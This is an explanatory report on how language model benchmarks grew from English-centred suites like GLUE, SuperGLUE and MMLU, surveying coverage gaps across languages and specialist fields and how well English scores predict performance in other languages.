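# Language Model Benchmarks Beyond English and General Text: Coverage Gaps and How They Are Filled

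## What is a language benchmark, and how did English become the default?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and regulators consult them when deciding how far to rely on one. Most of the best-known benchmarks consist of fairly general English text, such as news stories, encyclopedia articles, film reviews and questions from American exams. A high score on them doesn't show how well the same model would handle a letter in Swahili or a clause in a French employment contract. Researchers have tried to fill such gaps by translating English tests, writing new ones from local material, assembling whole suites for one language, and building tests for medicine, law and finance. All of this work borrows heavily from the vocabulary and format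 of a few English benchmarks that appeared between 2018 and 2020.

### What a benchmark contains

Each item comes with a reference answer that people have written or checked, and a metric scores how closely a model's answers match the references. The scored items form the test set. Many benchmarks also include a training set for teaching a model the task and a smaller development set for adjusting the model.

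A model that has already seen the test answers can repeat them without understanding anything, so some benchmark builders keep the answers private. *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark suite that combines several benchmarks into one overall score, used private test answers for four of its nine datasets. To get a score, users upload a system's answers to a website, which marks them and places the system on a public ranking called a leaderboard. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the harder successor, limited submissions to two a day and six a month, because someone with unlimited tries could tune a system to the hidden answers.

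Most suites also publish a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items, which depends heavily on who takes the test. For MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right. They put expert accuracy at 89.8%, a loose estimate based on the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where an exam had published results, and on what they call an educated guess elsewhere.

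Benchmark items mostly follow a handful of formats. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). One GLUE pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first does not entail the second, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight, but the second does entail the first.

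In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage and a question about it. In one SuperGLUE item, the question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's but never mentions Pepsi, so the model has to infer that the answer is no.

Multiple-choice knowledge questions come with no passage, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. One question in MMLU asks how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain. The correct answer is 46, but GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, chose 23, the number of chromosome pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

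### How scoring works

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. It works well only when the answers are evenly spread. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the right answer to 80 of them is "yes". A program that always answers "yes" scores 80% without reading the questions. Researchers call this score the majority-class baseline, and an accuracy figure on an unbalanced test means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

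F1 exposes the trick. It applies to one answer class at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true "yes" items that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the program that always answers "yes", precision on the "yes" class is 80/100 = 0.80 and recall is 80/80 = 1, so F1 is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. It finds none of the 20 "no" items, so its F1 on that class is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, (0.89 + 0)/2, or about 0.44, which reflects the program's poor performance better than its 80% accuracy does.

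The same thing happens on real tests. One inference task in SuperGLUE has three labels of unequal frequency, and always choosing the most common one gives an accuracy of 48.4% but a macro-F1 of only 21.7%. On the suite's pronoun task, where the model decides whether a given pronoun refers to a given noun, the majority-class baseline scored 65.1%, beating Google's BERT model at 64.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size.

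Exact match is a stricter metric that gives credit only when the whole answer agrees with the reference. In one SuperGLUE reading task, each question has a list of candidate answers, any number of which may be true, and the model must label every candidate correctly to get an exact match. The majority-class baseline scores an F1 of 61.1 over the individual candidates and 0.3 on exact match, while people score 81.8 and 51.9. A model with an exact-match score of 50 on this task is therefore close to human level, although 50 may look like random guessing.

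A suite must also combine its task results into one score. GLUE and SuperGLUE both use a macro-average, which gives every task the same weight regardless of size. The SuperGLUE team chose it because they had no fair way to weight the tasks, so 146 pronoun questions count as much as about 10,000 questions about news articles.

### The three templates

GLUE combined nine tasks, and its creators chose existing datasets that the field already considered challenging and interesting. The sentences came from film reviews, news, Wikipedia, fiction and the question site Quora. Researchers adopted the suite quickly, and scores soon rose. GPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert people. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of how the field uses such tests, describes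 how GLUE and SuperGLUE, which cover a range of tasks in a single popular language, became a general marker of progress.

The SuperGLUE team put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals and kept eight. Tasks had to test understanding of English texts, and the team excluded any that needed specialist knowledge, such as those based on medical notes or scientific papers. These rules were sensible for a test that most college-educated English speakers were meant to be able to pass, but they left out other languages and professional text by design. At launch, the best BERT-based system averaged 71.5 against a human baseline of 89.8. About a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that models were again performing at essentially human level.

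MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) shifted the focus towards specialist knowledge. Students collected its 15,908 four-choice questions by hand from free online sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many are practice questions for American exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the medical licensing examination. Unlike GLUE, MMLU needs no large training set. Each prompt contains up to five solved questions from the subject, followed by a new one for the model to answer. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than the 25% expected from random guessing. The largest scored 43.9% overall and did best on US foreign policy, at 69%.

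That recipe is easy to copy. Any country that publishes its school and professional exams has the raw material, and four-choice questions are trivial to mark. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) reused MMLU's name and most of its paper's title. Other benchmarks, including a Russian SuperGLUE, adopted GLUE's format.

The original benchmarks are no longer useful for testing the strongest current models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier systems now meet or exceed the human baseline on both SuperGLUE and MMLU. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024, has ten answer options instead of four. By early 2026, the 15 leading models all scored above 87% on it, with the best at 91.2%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests from its evaluations. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*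 gives contamination, meaning test items appearing in a model's training data, as one possible reason for such high scores.

This condition is usually called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest observed. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the expected noise in the scores, and found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. That count is sensitive to the noise estimate, which used only the square root of the test size to stop very large tests from dominating. With the full size, just 18% of the benchmarks keep the same saturation label, although their order from most to least saturated hardly changes. Of the 60 benchmarks, 44 are in English only, even though the team searched specifically for multilingual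 ones to round out the sample.

### How English became the unstated default

English became the default mostly because it was convenient, first of all because so much English text was available. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, more than is available in most languages. Labelled data is just as unevenly distributed across languages. In August 2019, a catalogue that researchers fill in when they submit papers to certain conferences listed 961 resources for English, 216 for German and 103 for Japanese. Anyone who assembles a suite from existing datasets, as the GLUE team did, therefore has more to choose from in English.

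The supply of annotators also favoured English. Crowdworkers produced the sentence pairs in GLUE's largest inference dataset, and most of SuperGLUE's human baselines come from workers hired on Mechanical Turk. Benchmark builders can do the same in another language only if enough of its speakers take such work. Otherwise, they have to find and train annotators themselves.

In a 2019 essay in The Gradient, *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, University of Washington linguist Emily M. Bender describes a feedback loop in conference reviewing that favors English. Reviewers tend to regard work on other languages as "language specific" and therefore less important than the same work on English. They also mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task, and cannot judge a paper that offers no comparison with that English result. This gives researchers who want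 to publish good reason to study English, as 90% of the papers at one leading conference did in 2016.

Bender argues that this cycle continues because of the misconception that English can represent language in general. English is a poor choice in several respects. Written English separates words with spaces, whereas software for Chinese, Japanese or Thai often has to find the word boundaries first. English words also have few forms and follow a fairly rigid order. A method that depends on any of these features may fail in other languages, and tests only in English won't reveal the failure.

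In a 2011 paper, Bender advised authors to state which language they study even when it is English, because leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". The advice caught on in 2019, when four researchers independently attached her name to it. The Bender rule is now usually stated as "Always name the language(s) you're working on."

Mohammad (2019) found evidence the same year that authors were not doing so. *The State of NLP Literature* is a study of the main archive of papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that deals with computers and human language. Mohammad searched the titles of 44,896 papers for the names of 122 languages. Chinese came first with 1,952 titles. English came second with 1,339, ahead of French with 784, even though the field does far more work on English than on any other language. Mohammad's explanation is that papers on English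 often don't name the language.

A paper's title may omit the language even when the abstract or body names it, so Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) examined whole papers in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* They checked 970 by hand and used classifiers to extend the analysis to nearly 14,000 from two conferences. Among the hand-checked papers, 90% of those from LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, named their language, compared with 55% of those from ACL, the field's leading general conference. Some of the other ACL papers were theoretical and had no particular language to name, but 32% of the ACL sample should have named one and did not. Whenever the team could identify the unnamed language, it was English. The share of ACL papers naming their language rose in 2020, the year after Bender's essay, but one year is too little evidence to credit the essay.

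The three template benchmarks, GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, give English little or no mention. The titles of GLUE and SuperGLUE refer to "language understanding" without naming a language, and neither abstract mentions English. The GLUE paper first mentions English in its third section, and the SuperGLUE paper does so in its introduction. The main text of the MMLU paper never states that the questions are in English.

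## How unevenly are languages and subjects covered?

Researchers who work on English often don't name the language, so searching papers for the word "English" can't measure the coverage gap. Several teams have instead labelled large collections of papers, benchmarks and the reports that developers publish with new models. English is the most common language in all three. How much less the other languages are covered depends in large part on what each team counted, which is why some of the best-known figures seem to contradict each other.

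### Six classes of languages

Many of these counts sort languages with a scheme that Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. The paper opens by comparing two unnamed national languages. One has 29 million native speakers and about 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. The catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, which distribute language data, held 69 items for the larger language and 2 for the smaller.

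To see how common such contrasts are, the team compared 2,485 languages by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each has. It estimated unlabelled text, from which models learn a language, by counting Wikipedia pages. It estimated labelled data, such as reviews that annotators have marked as positive or negative, by counting datasets in the same two catalogues. The languages fell into six groups.

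| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Data available in 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
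| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Nearly as much text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both | English, Japanese |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages but only about a seventh of the speakers. The seven languages of class 5 account for about a third of the speakers, so a benchmark can reach many people while covering almost none of the world's languages. The neglected languages also differ in structure. In a database of grammatical features such as word order, Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 possible feature values occur only in classes 0 to 2. Researchers who test a model only on classes 3 to 5 don't learn how it handles those patterns.

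A language's class depends on which data sources are counted. Both catalogues charge fees, and many datasets never enter them. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) repeated the classification with the addition of datasets from Hugging Face, a free public repository. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. Languages in the same class can also differ widely in number of speakers and technological support. Class 1 included both Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and was supported by Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which has 1 million and was missing from Google Translate, Facebook's list of languages and the main multilingual models of the time.

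Researchers still use the 2020 classes for lack of a better standard, but they disagree about which ones count as "low-resource". *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of work in which language models grade other models' answers, applies the term to classes 0 to 3. It warns that the classes may understate the data available today. Other teams apply the term only to classes 0 to 2. Some papers call Basque low-resource, although it belongs to class 4.

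### What conference papers study

The most recent figure for papers comes from a study of peer review. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) gathered reviews of 7,906 papers from six rounds of leading language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of those papers, 6,152 (78%) studied only English. Another 350 (4%) studied a single language other than English, about half of them Chinese. A further 903 named several languages. The rest either claimed to be multilingual without naming any languages or dealt with no particular language.

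A language model assigned these labels from titles and abstracts. It was told to count a paper as English if the abstract named no language but used a well-known English benchmark. That rule is reasonable, since Ducel and colleagues found that the unnamed language was English in every case they could identify. The model's labels matched hand labels on 93 of 100 test papers, and most of its mistakes involved multilingual papers with an unclear list of languages or papers that assume English without stating it. The 78% figure is lower than the 90% that Bender gave for one conference in 2016, but the conferences and methods differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

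The same study bears on Bender's complaint that reviewers treat work on languages other than English as less important. The team looked for comments that faulted or praised a paper for its choice of language rather than its merits. In one example, a reviewer wanted a paper that was explicitly about Korean to test its method on Japanese too. A model flagged such comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. About 70% of the flagged reviews were negative, and the rest gave unjustified praise. Negative comments of this kind were most common for dataset and benchmark papers, appearing in 2.2% of their reviews, compared with 0.7% for papers presenting new models. These rates are small, and they rest on an imperfect classifier, with a macro-F1 of 87 on human-labelled examples. The reviews also come mostly from accepted papers,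 so if biased reviews contributed to some rejections, the real rates are higher.

New datasets follow a similar pattern. *Revealing Trends in Datasets from the 2022 ACL and EMNLP Conferences* (Atuhurra and Kamigaito, 2024) covers the 92 papers that introduced datasets at these two top conferences. Most of the datasets were in English. Of the 17 listed in a single other language, more than half are Chinese.

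*Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) describes the field's prototype experiment as taking a standard model design, applying it to an English dataset, and trying to raise accuracy or F1. Most papers depart from this prototype in only one respect. Work on other languages tends to change nothing else, and work on making models more efficient typically uses only English data. A medical test in Swahili would depart from the prototype in both language and subject, which helps to explain why gaps in the two tend to coincide.

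### Which languages stand for the rest

No team can test a model on thousands of languages, so researchers pick a sample and often describe it as "typologically diverse". Typology is the branch of linguistics that classifies languages by their structure. Calling a sample typologically diverse suggests that results should carry over to languages outside it. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, identified 110 papers that make this claim and found no shared definition. Some papers gave no justification, some counted language families, and some chose grammatical features from a database. Four did not name their languages. The others used a median of 11, and English was the most common choice, followed by German, Russian and Finnish. No language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

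The team then measured how diverse each sample was by averaging published distances between the syntax of every pair of languages in it. On this scale Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The least diverse sample consisted of English, French and Spanish. Adding languages did not reliably increase diversity. Samples of more than 30 languages mostly averaged between 0.6 and 0.7, because the languages that researchers can easily add tend to be close relatives of the ones they already have. MKQA, a question-answering dataset in 25 languages, scored a typical 0.61. Its languages include six Germanic ones (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, English, German and Dutch).

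An unbalanced sample of languages can inflate a model's average score. XTREME-R, a popular suite that covers 50 languages across ten tasks, was presented as diverse, but in every task most of the languages express grammar mainly through word endings, and none relies strongly on prefixes. Ploeger and colleagues recalculated the results to give each grammatical type, rather than each language, equal weight. On a task that involves finding a sentence's translation, the score of XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook, fell from 77 to about 65. On some other tasks the score barely changed or rose slightly. The recalculated averages also have a weakness, since a type may consist of a single language whose score then counts as much as the average of 28 others. But they show that a multilingual average depends heavily on which languages are chosen.

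### What the benchmarks cover

The largest survey of benchmarks outside English is *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 370,000 records from a preprint server, covering 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to screen the abstracts and checked the remaining papers by hand, which left 2,024. Three of the researchers then recorded each paper's languages, tasks, subject area and translation method, among other details. The survey excludes unlabelled data, training data, machine translation datasets, and datasets that mix text with images or sound.

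The collection also excludes benchmarks that are only in English. English still appeared most often, nearly 1,000 times, ahead of Chinese, Spanish, French and German, probably because multilingual benchmarks usually include English for comparison. Institutions in five countries (China, India, Germany, the UK and the US) produced at least 40% of the collection.

A more recent audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026), examines fewer benchmarks in more detail. It splits 51 multilingual benchmarks into 242 separate datasets, because 22 of the 51 are at least partly collections of existing datasets and counting the benchmarks whole would include the same material several times. A language model extracted each dataset's languages, tasks and sources from the published papers, and people verified the results.

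The 51 benchmarks cover 219 languages, but unevenly. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, and the counts drop steeply after that. Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages covered, with 62, mainly because researchers built a few benchmarks specifically for African languages. Europe has 45 and South Asia 43. Oceania has 2, although people there speak more than 1,400 languages. Some of this unevenness comes from the sample. About 15 of the 51 benchmarks are devoted to languages of India, where the team works, which probably helps explain why Hindi ranks near the top.

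The paper is inconsistent about the share of languages that appear in only one dataset. The share is 36% in the abstract and 48 of 219, or 37%, in the main text, but 48 of 219 is actually 22%. If 36% is right, the count should be about 79. Either way, dozens of languages depend on a single dataset, so nobody can check a score in those languages against a second test.

Coverage varies widely among the languages that do appear. The audit divides tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, mathematics, coding and safety. The best-resourced languages (ten by the audit's count, against seven in Joshi's table) have a median of 14 categories each, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have one to three. For class 0, translation makes up 29% of the entries and sentiment or other classification 25%, while coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. A developer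 could therefore report results in a class 0 language without having tested whether the model can follow instructions in it.

### Are most of these tests translations?

Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of their benchmarks involve no translation, while Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of theirs are translated from English. Both figures can be right, because Wu's team counted papers and Uppadhyay's team counted each pairing of a dataset with a language.

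Suppose one team translates an English test into 30 languages, while two other teams each write an original test, one in Turkish and one in Amharic. Translation accounts for one of the three papers (33%) but 30 of the 32 benchmark-language pairs (94%). Translating a test into another language takes little extra work, so a translated dataset tends to cover many languages and account for a large share of the pairs.

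The audit's own figures support this explanation. When Uppadhyay and colleagues counted whole datasets, 53% were original, 35% were translations, and the rest were adapted or mixed, which is much closer to Wu's result. The remaining difference probably comes from the two samples. Wu's collection includes single-language tests, which authors often write from scratch, while the audit concentrates on multilingual benchmarks.

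Wu's figure shows what benchmark builders usually do, while Uppadhyay's shows what a speaker of a given language is likely to find. The least-resourced languages fare worse than average, with only about 20% of class 0 entries being original, against roughly 40% for class 5. Wu and colleagues also found that an original Chinese test matched users' preferences better than translated ones did. The audit found that the datasets that cover the most languages tend to have the least local content.

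### Which subjects the tests cover

Subjects are covered as unevenly as languages. News makes up 17.0% of Wu's collection, social media 13.3% and Wikipedia 9.6%, about 40% in total. Education, literature, technology and politics each supply between 6% and 7%, health 4.5% and law 3.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since anyone can collect news articles and social media posts, but good data from specialised fields is hard to obtain. Task formats are uneven too. Two-thirds of the papers set tasks such as classification, in which the model chooses among given answers. Only 23.5% deal purely with generating text, which is much of what people now use these models for.

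Many benchmarks for medicine, a neglected subject, have appeared since Wu's survey ended, but most are in English, so the language gap largely remains. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical benchmarks, 370 of them from 2025 or 2026, and found that 88% include English. When each benchmark is counted once for every language it includes, English accounts for 65% of the total, Chinese for 13%, and Spanish, in third place, for less than 3%. More than two-thirds of the benchmarks came from the United States or China.

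Language coverage is changing a little more in legal research. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023), a survey, reports that the share of papers on English has stayed roughly constant, while work on Chinese has grown substantially and the range of other languages has slowly widened. The survey covers only papers written in English, so it probably misses legal work that French or Brazilian researchers publish in their own languages. Safety testing, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests or produces abuse, is more like medicine. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English.

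### What developers report

A benchmark helps users only if developers run it and publish the scores. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and eight were closed. Developers reported no multilingual dataset for 35% of the releases.

The team also tabulated which multilingual datasets each model's developer had reported, and 93% of the table is empty. Developers cannot be expected to run every regional test, but even the three most popular datasets, INCLUDE (knowledge), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (mathematics), each appear in only 4 of the 23 releases. A buyer comparing two models in Vietnamese will therefore seldom find scores for both on the same test. Developers almost never cited locally written tests for African, Indian or Turkic languages.

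The audit gave each release one point for each of five disclosures: the languages in the training data, any multilingual test, the list of languages tested, a method for detecting contamination, and the results of that check. The average was 1.87 out of 5. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 and closed models 0.75. No developer of a closed model disclosed the mix of training languages, and only one of the eight listed the languages it had tested. Three of the 23 developers reported any check for contamination, although the audit found signs of contamination in several older multilingual tests.

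Some gaps reflect developers' priorities. The makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, describe it as "very English centric". The Indian company Sarvam trained a model on 22 Indian languages but reported results mainly on its own new test, with a language model as the judge. Safety has the least coverage. Only four of the 23 releases included a multilingual safety evaluation: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The audit can only cover what developers publish. Some may well test more languages in private, but outsiders can't rely on tests they have never seen.

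Developers also like to quote their position on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Users write the prompts themselves, but English still appears to dominate. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of popular evaluations, examined 600 conversations from a public archive of one million. Of these, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations, while Chinese speakers make up 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. The archive dates from 2023, so today's mix of voters may be broader.

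## Does a good score in English predict good performance in other languages?

Developers publish so few multilingual results that someone choosing a model for Bengali or Yoruba often has only English scores to go on. Those scores are sometimes a fair guide, since the strongest models of late 2026 answer exam questions almost as well in widely spoken languages as in English. But two models with nearly the same English score have scored 30 points apart in African languages, and exam scores are a poor guide to a model's grammar or how it handles dangerous requests.

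### Why English scores might carry over

A multilingual model is a single network trained on text in many languages. If it stores a fact or a way of solving a problem in a form that doesn't depend on the language, the model has to learn it only once, and an English test measures it for every language the model can read. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) reviews studies that look for this kind of sharing inside models. Studies of early, small models gave mixed results. In larger ones, researchers have found that representations of number, gender and tense overlap heavily between languages, and that similar mechanisms match verbs to their subjects in English and Spanish. Models trained mostly on English also seem to use it to some degree as an internal "pivot" when working in other languages. That would make their English abilities available in those languages, but only if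 they understand the question well enough to reach the pivot.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, tested directly whether ability transfers between languages. They trained six small models, each on 500 billion tokens of English and Chinese, and varied the mix. When they took a model whose training text was only a tenth Chinese and replaced 10 billion tokens of that text with English passages paired with their Chinese translations, its Chinese results matched those of a model trained on five times as much Chinese. Using 40 billion tokens of paired text brought little further gain and worsened results on one task. Both languages have abundant text, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a language with little text, such as Wolof.

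The most favourable published scores come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for software developers, compares four current models on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. It gives results for 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. These are six of them:

| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
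|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reaches at least 99.2% of its English score in every listed language except Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, covers more languages. It reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across all 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa, up from 93.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages.

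Reporting scores as a percentage of the English score makes the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. If a model gets 95% of the questions right in English, a relative score of 98.5% in Yoruba means it gets 93.6% right. It then makes 6.4 errors per hundred questions instead of 5, over a quarter more. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer. For some scores, these exclusions reach 1.7% of the questions, about the size of Fable 5.2's whole Yoruba gap.

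### Larger gaps on broader tests

Results on other kinds of tests look worse than those on Global-MMLU. Han and colleagues built MuBench by translating 12 English benchmarks into the 61 languages with the most native speakers. If an item failed their checks in one language, they dropped it from all of them, so every language has the same questions. They translated the items with OpenAI's GPT-4o and also tested that model, which may have had an advantage in reading its own wording.

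Even so, GPT-4o scored lower outside English, and the gap varied by benchmark. On MMLU questions, its average across languages was only 2.3 points below its English score. The drop was 11.2 points on natural language inference, 10.8 on choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, and 10.4 on working out what a pronoun refers to. Only one of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, a story-completion test with near-perfect English scores, had a smaller gap than MMLU. A developer who reports only translated MMLU is therefore probably reporting one of the smaller gaps.

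Making models larger did not reliably close the gap either. On the pronoun test, where guessing gives 50%, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series scored 54% in English and 50% on average across languages. The largest, with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 78% and 59%, a much wider gap. The small model's gap was narrow only because it could hardly do the task in any language. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap starts to close once a model nears its ceiling in English. This may partly explain why the newest models score so evenly across languages on MMLU, where English scores have little room left to rise.

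MuBench also measures whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in two languages. For languages *l* and *l′* and a set of *N* questions, the multilingual consistency score is

MLC(l, l′) = (number of questions with the same chosen answer in both languages) / N

The measure also counts wrong answers that match across languages. It can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right in both Swahili and English might be getting the same 70 right, or as few as 40 of the same questions. In the first case, its knowledge probably carries over from one language to the other. In the second, which questions it can answer depends heavily on the language they are asked in.

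On a test of simple facts, GPT-4o's answers matched 66% of the time on average across all pairs of languages, and 75% when one of the two was English. Most models showed the same pattern, which fits the idea that they use English as a pivot. Related languages also tended to agree with each other, especially Croatian and Serbian. But consistency means little without accuracy. A small Gemma 3 model scored 33% on three-way inference, no better than guessing, yet its answers matched across languages 86% of the time, probably because it chose the same label for nearly every item. Han and colleagues recommend reporting consistency and accuracy together.

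The gaps are wider in the languages that MuBench mostly leaves out. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and a later revision added newer models. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) had the highest average score, 59.6, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 58.5. The best open-weight model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 47.7. These averages mix accuracy with F1 and measures of translation quality, so 59.6 is not a share of correct answers. They also use the best result from up to five wordings of each prompt, which gives the models an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use.

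Smaller models trained for a single task did better than GPT-4o on most of the tasks that had training data, averaging 70.4 against its 58.1. They scored 84.6 at finding the names of people and places in text, where GPT-4o scored 40.7. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on inference and topic classification. Its lower scores came from having learned the languages less well, not from the languages being too hard for current methods.

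To compare with English, Ojo and colleagues used a smaller version of their benchmark with seven tasks and 14 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, averaged 80.0 and 39.9. The contrast is sharpest in school mathematics problems. The two models scored nearly the same in English, with 88.8 for GPT-4o and 86.8 for Llama, but in the African languages GPT-4o scored 57.3 and Llama 26.5.

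The widest coverage, between 100 and 200 languages depending on the task, comes from a public dashboard that re-tests models every day as new ones appear. Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann built it at Germany's development ministry, its development agency and a national AI research centre, and describe it in *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025). It combines translation, topic classification, question answering, factual accuracy and mathematics into one score per language. At the time of the paper, French, Spanish, Portuguese and German scored high relative to their numbers of speakers, while Swahili scored poorly despite having many speakers.

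To cover so much, the dashboard uses only ten questions per model, task and language in each run, which makes individual scores imprecise. A model that would get 70% on a long test will score between 50% and 90% on ten questions about nine times out of ten. Pomerenke and colleagues also used Google's translation software to fill in missing languages, including 61 for the MMLU questions, and a bad translation can lower a good model's score. Averages over many scores are more trustworthy than any single score because the errors partly cancel out.

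### What an English test cannot contain

Translated exams test whether a model understands a language well enough to answer questions in it, but not whether it has mastered the grammar. An English grammar test doesn't test this either, because much of the grammar of other languages doesn't exist in English. English marks case (whether a word is the subject or the object, for instance) only on pronouns such as "he" and "him", while Russian and Finnish mark it on nouns too. English verbs also don't change with the gender of the subject, as some French verb forms do. In *la fille est tombée* ("the girl fell"), *tombée* ends in an extra *e* because the subject is feminine.

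Writing systems pose additional problems. Yoruba uses accents to mark tone, and people often leave them out when typing. Ojo and colleagues removed the marks from sentences in five African languages and asked models to restore them. GPT-4o scored 54.9, compared with 79.4 for a model trained specifically for the task.

Jumelet and colleagues built the broadest grammar test so far, MultiBLiMP, which covers 101 languages. It consists of minimal pairs like "The boys walk" and "The boys walks", in which the sentences differ in one word and only one is grammatical. Researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to each sentence and count the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Guessing gives 50%.

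The team generated its 128,321 pairs from two collections that linguists annotated by hand. A program finds a sentence with a subject and a verb, looks up the verb's other forms, and swaps in one that doesn't agree with the subject. But the altered sentence may still be grammatical. In Turkish, "the boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. To avoid such pairs, the program first counts how often subjects and verbs match in real text. Dutch plural subjects that come before the verb take a plural verb 99% of the time, but Turkish ones do so only 16% of the time, so the program discards the Turkish pairs.

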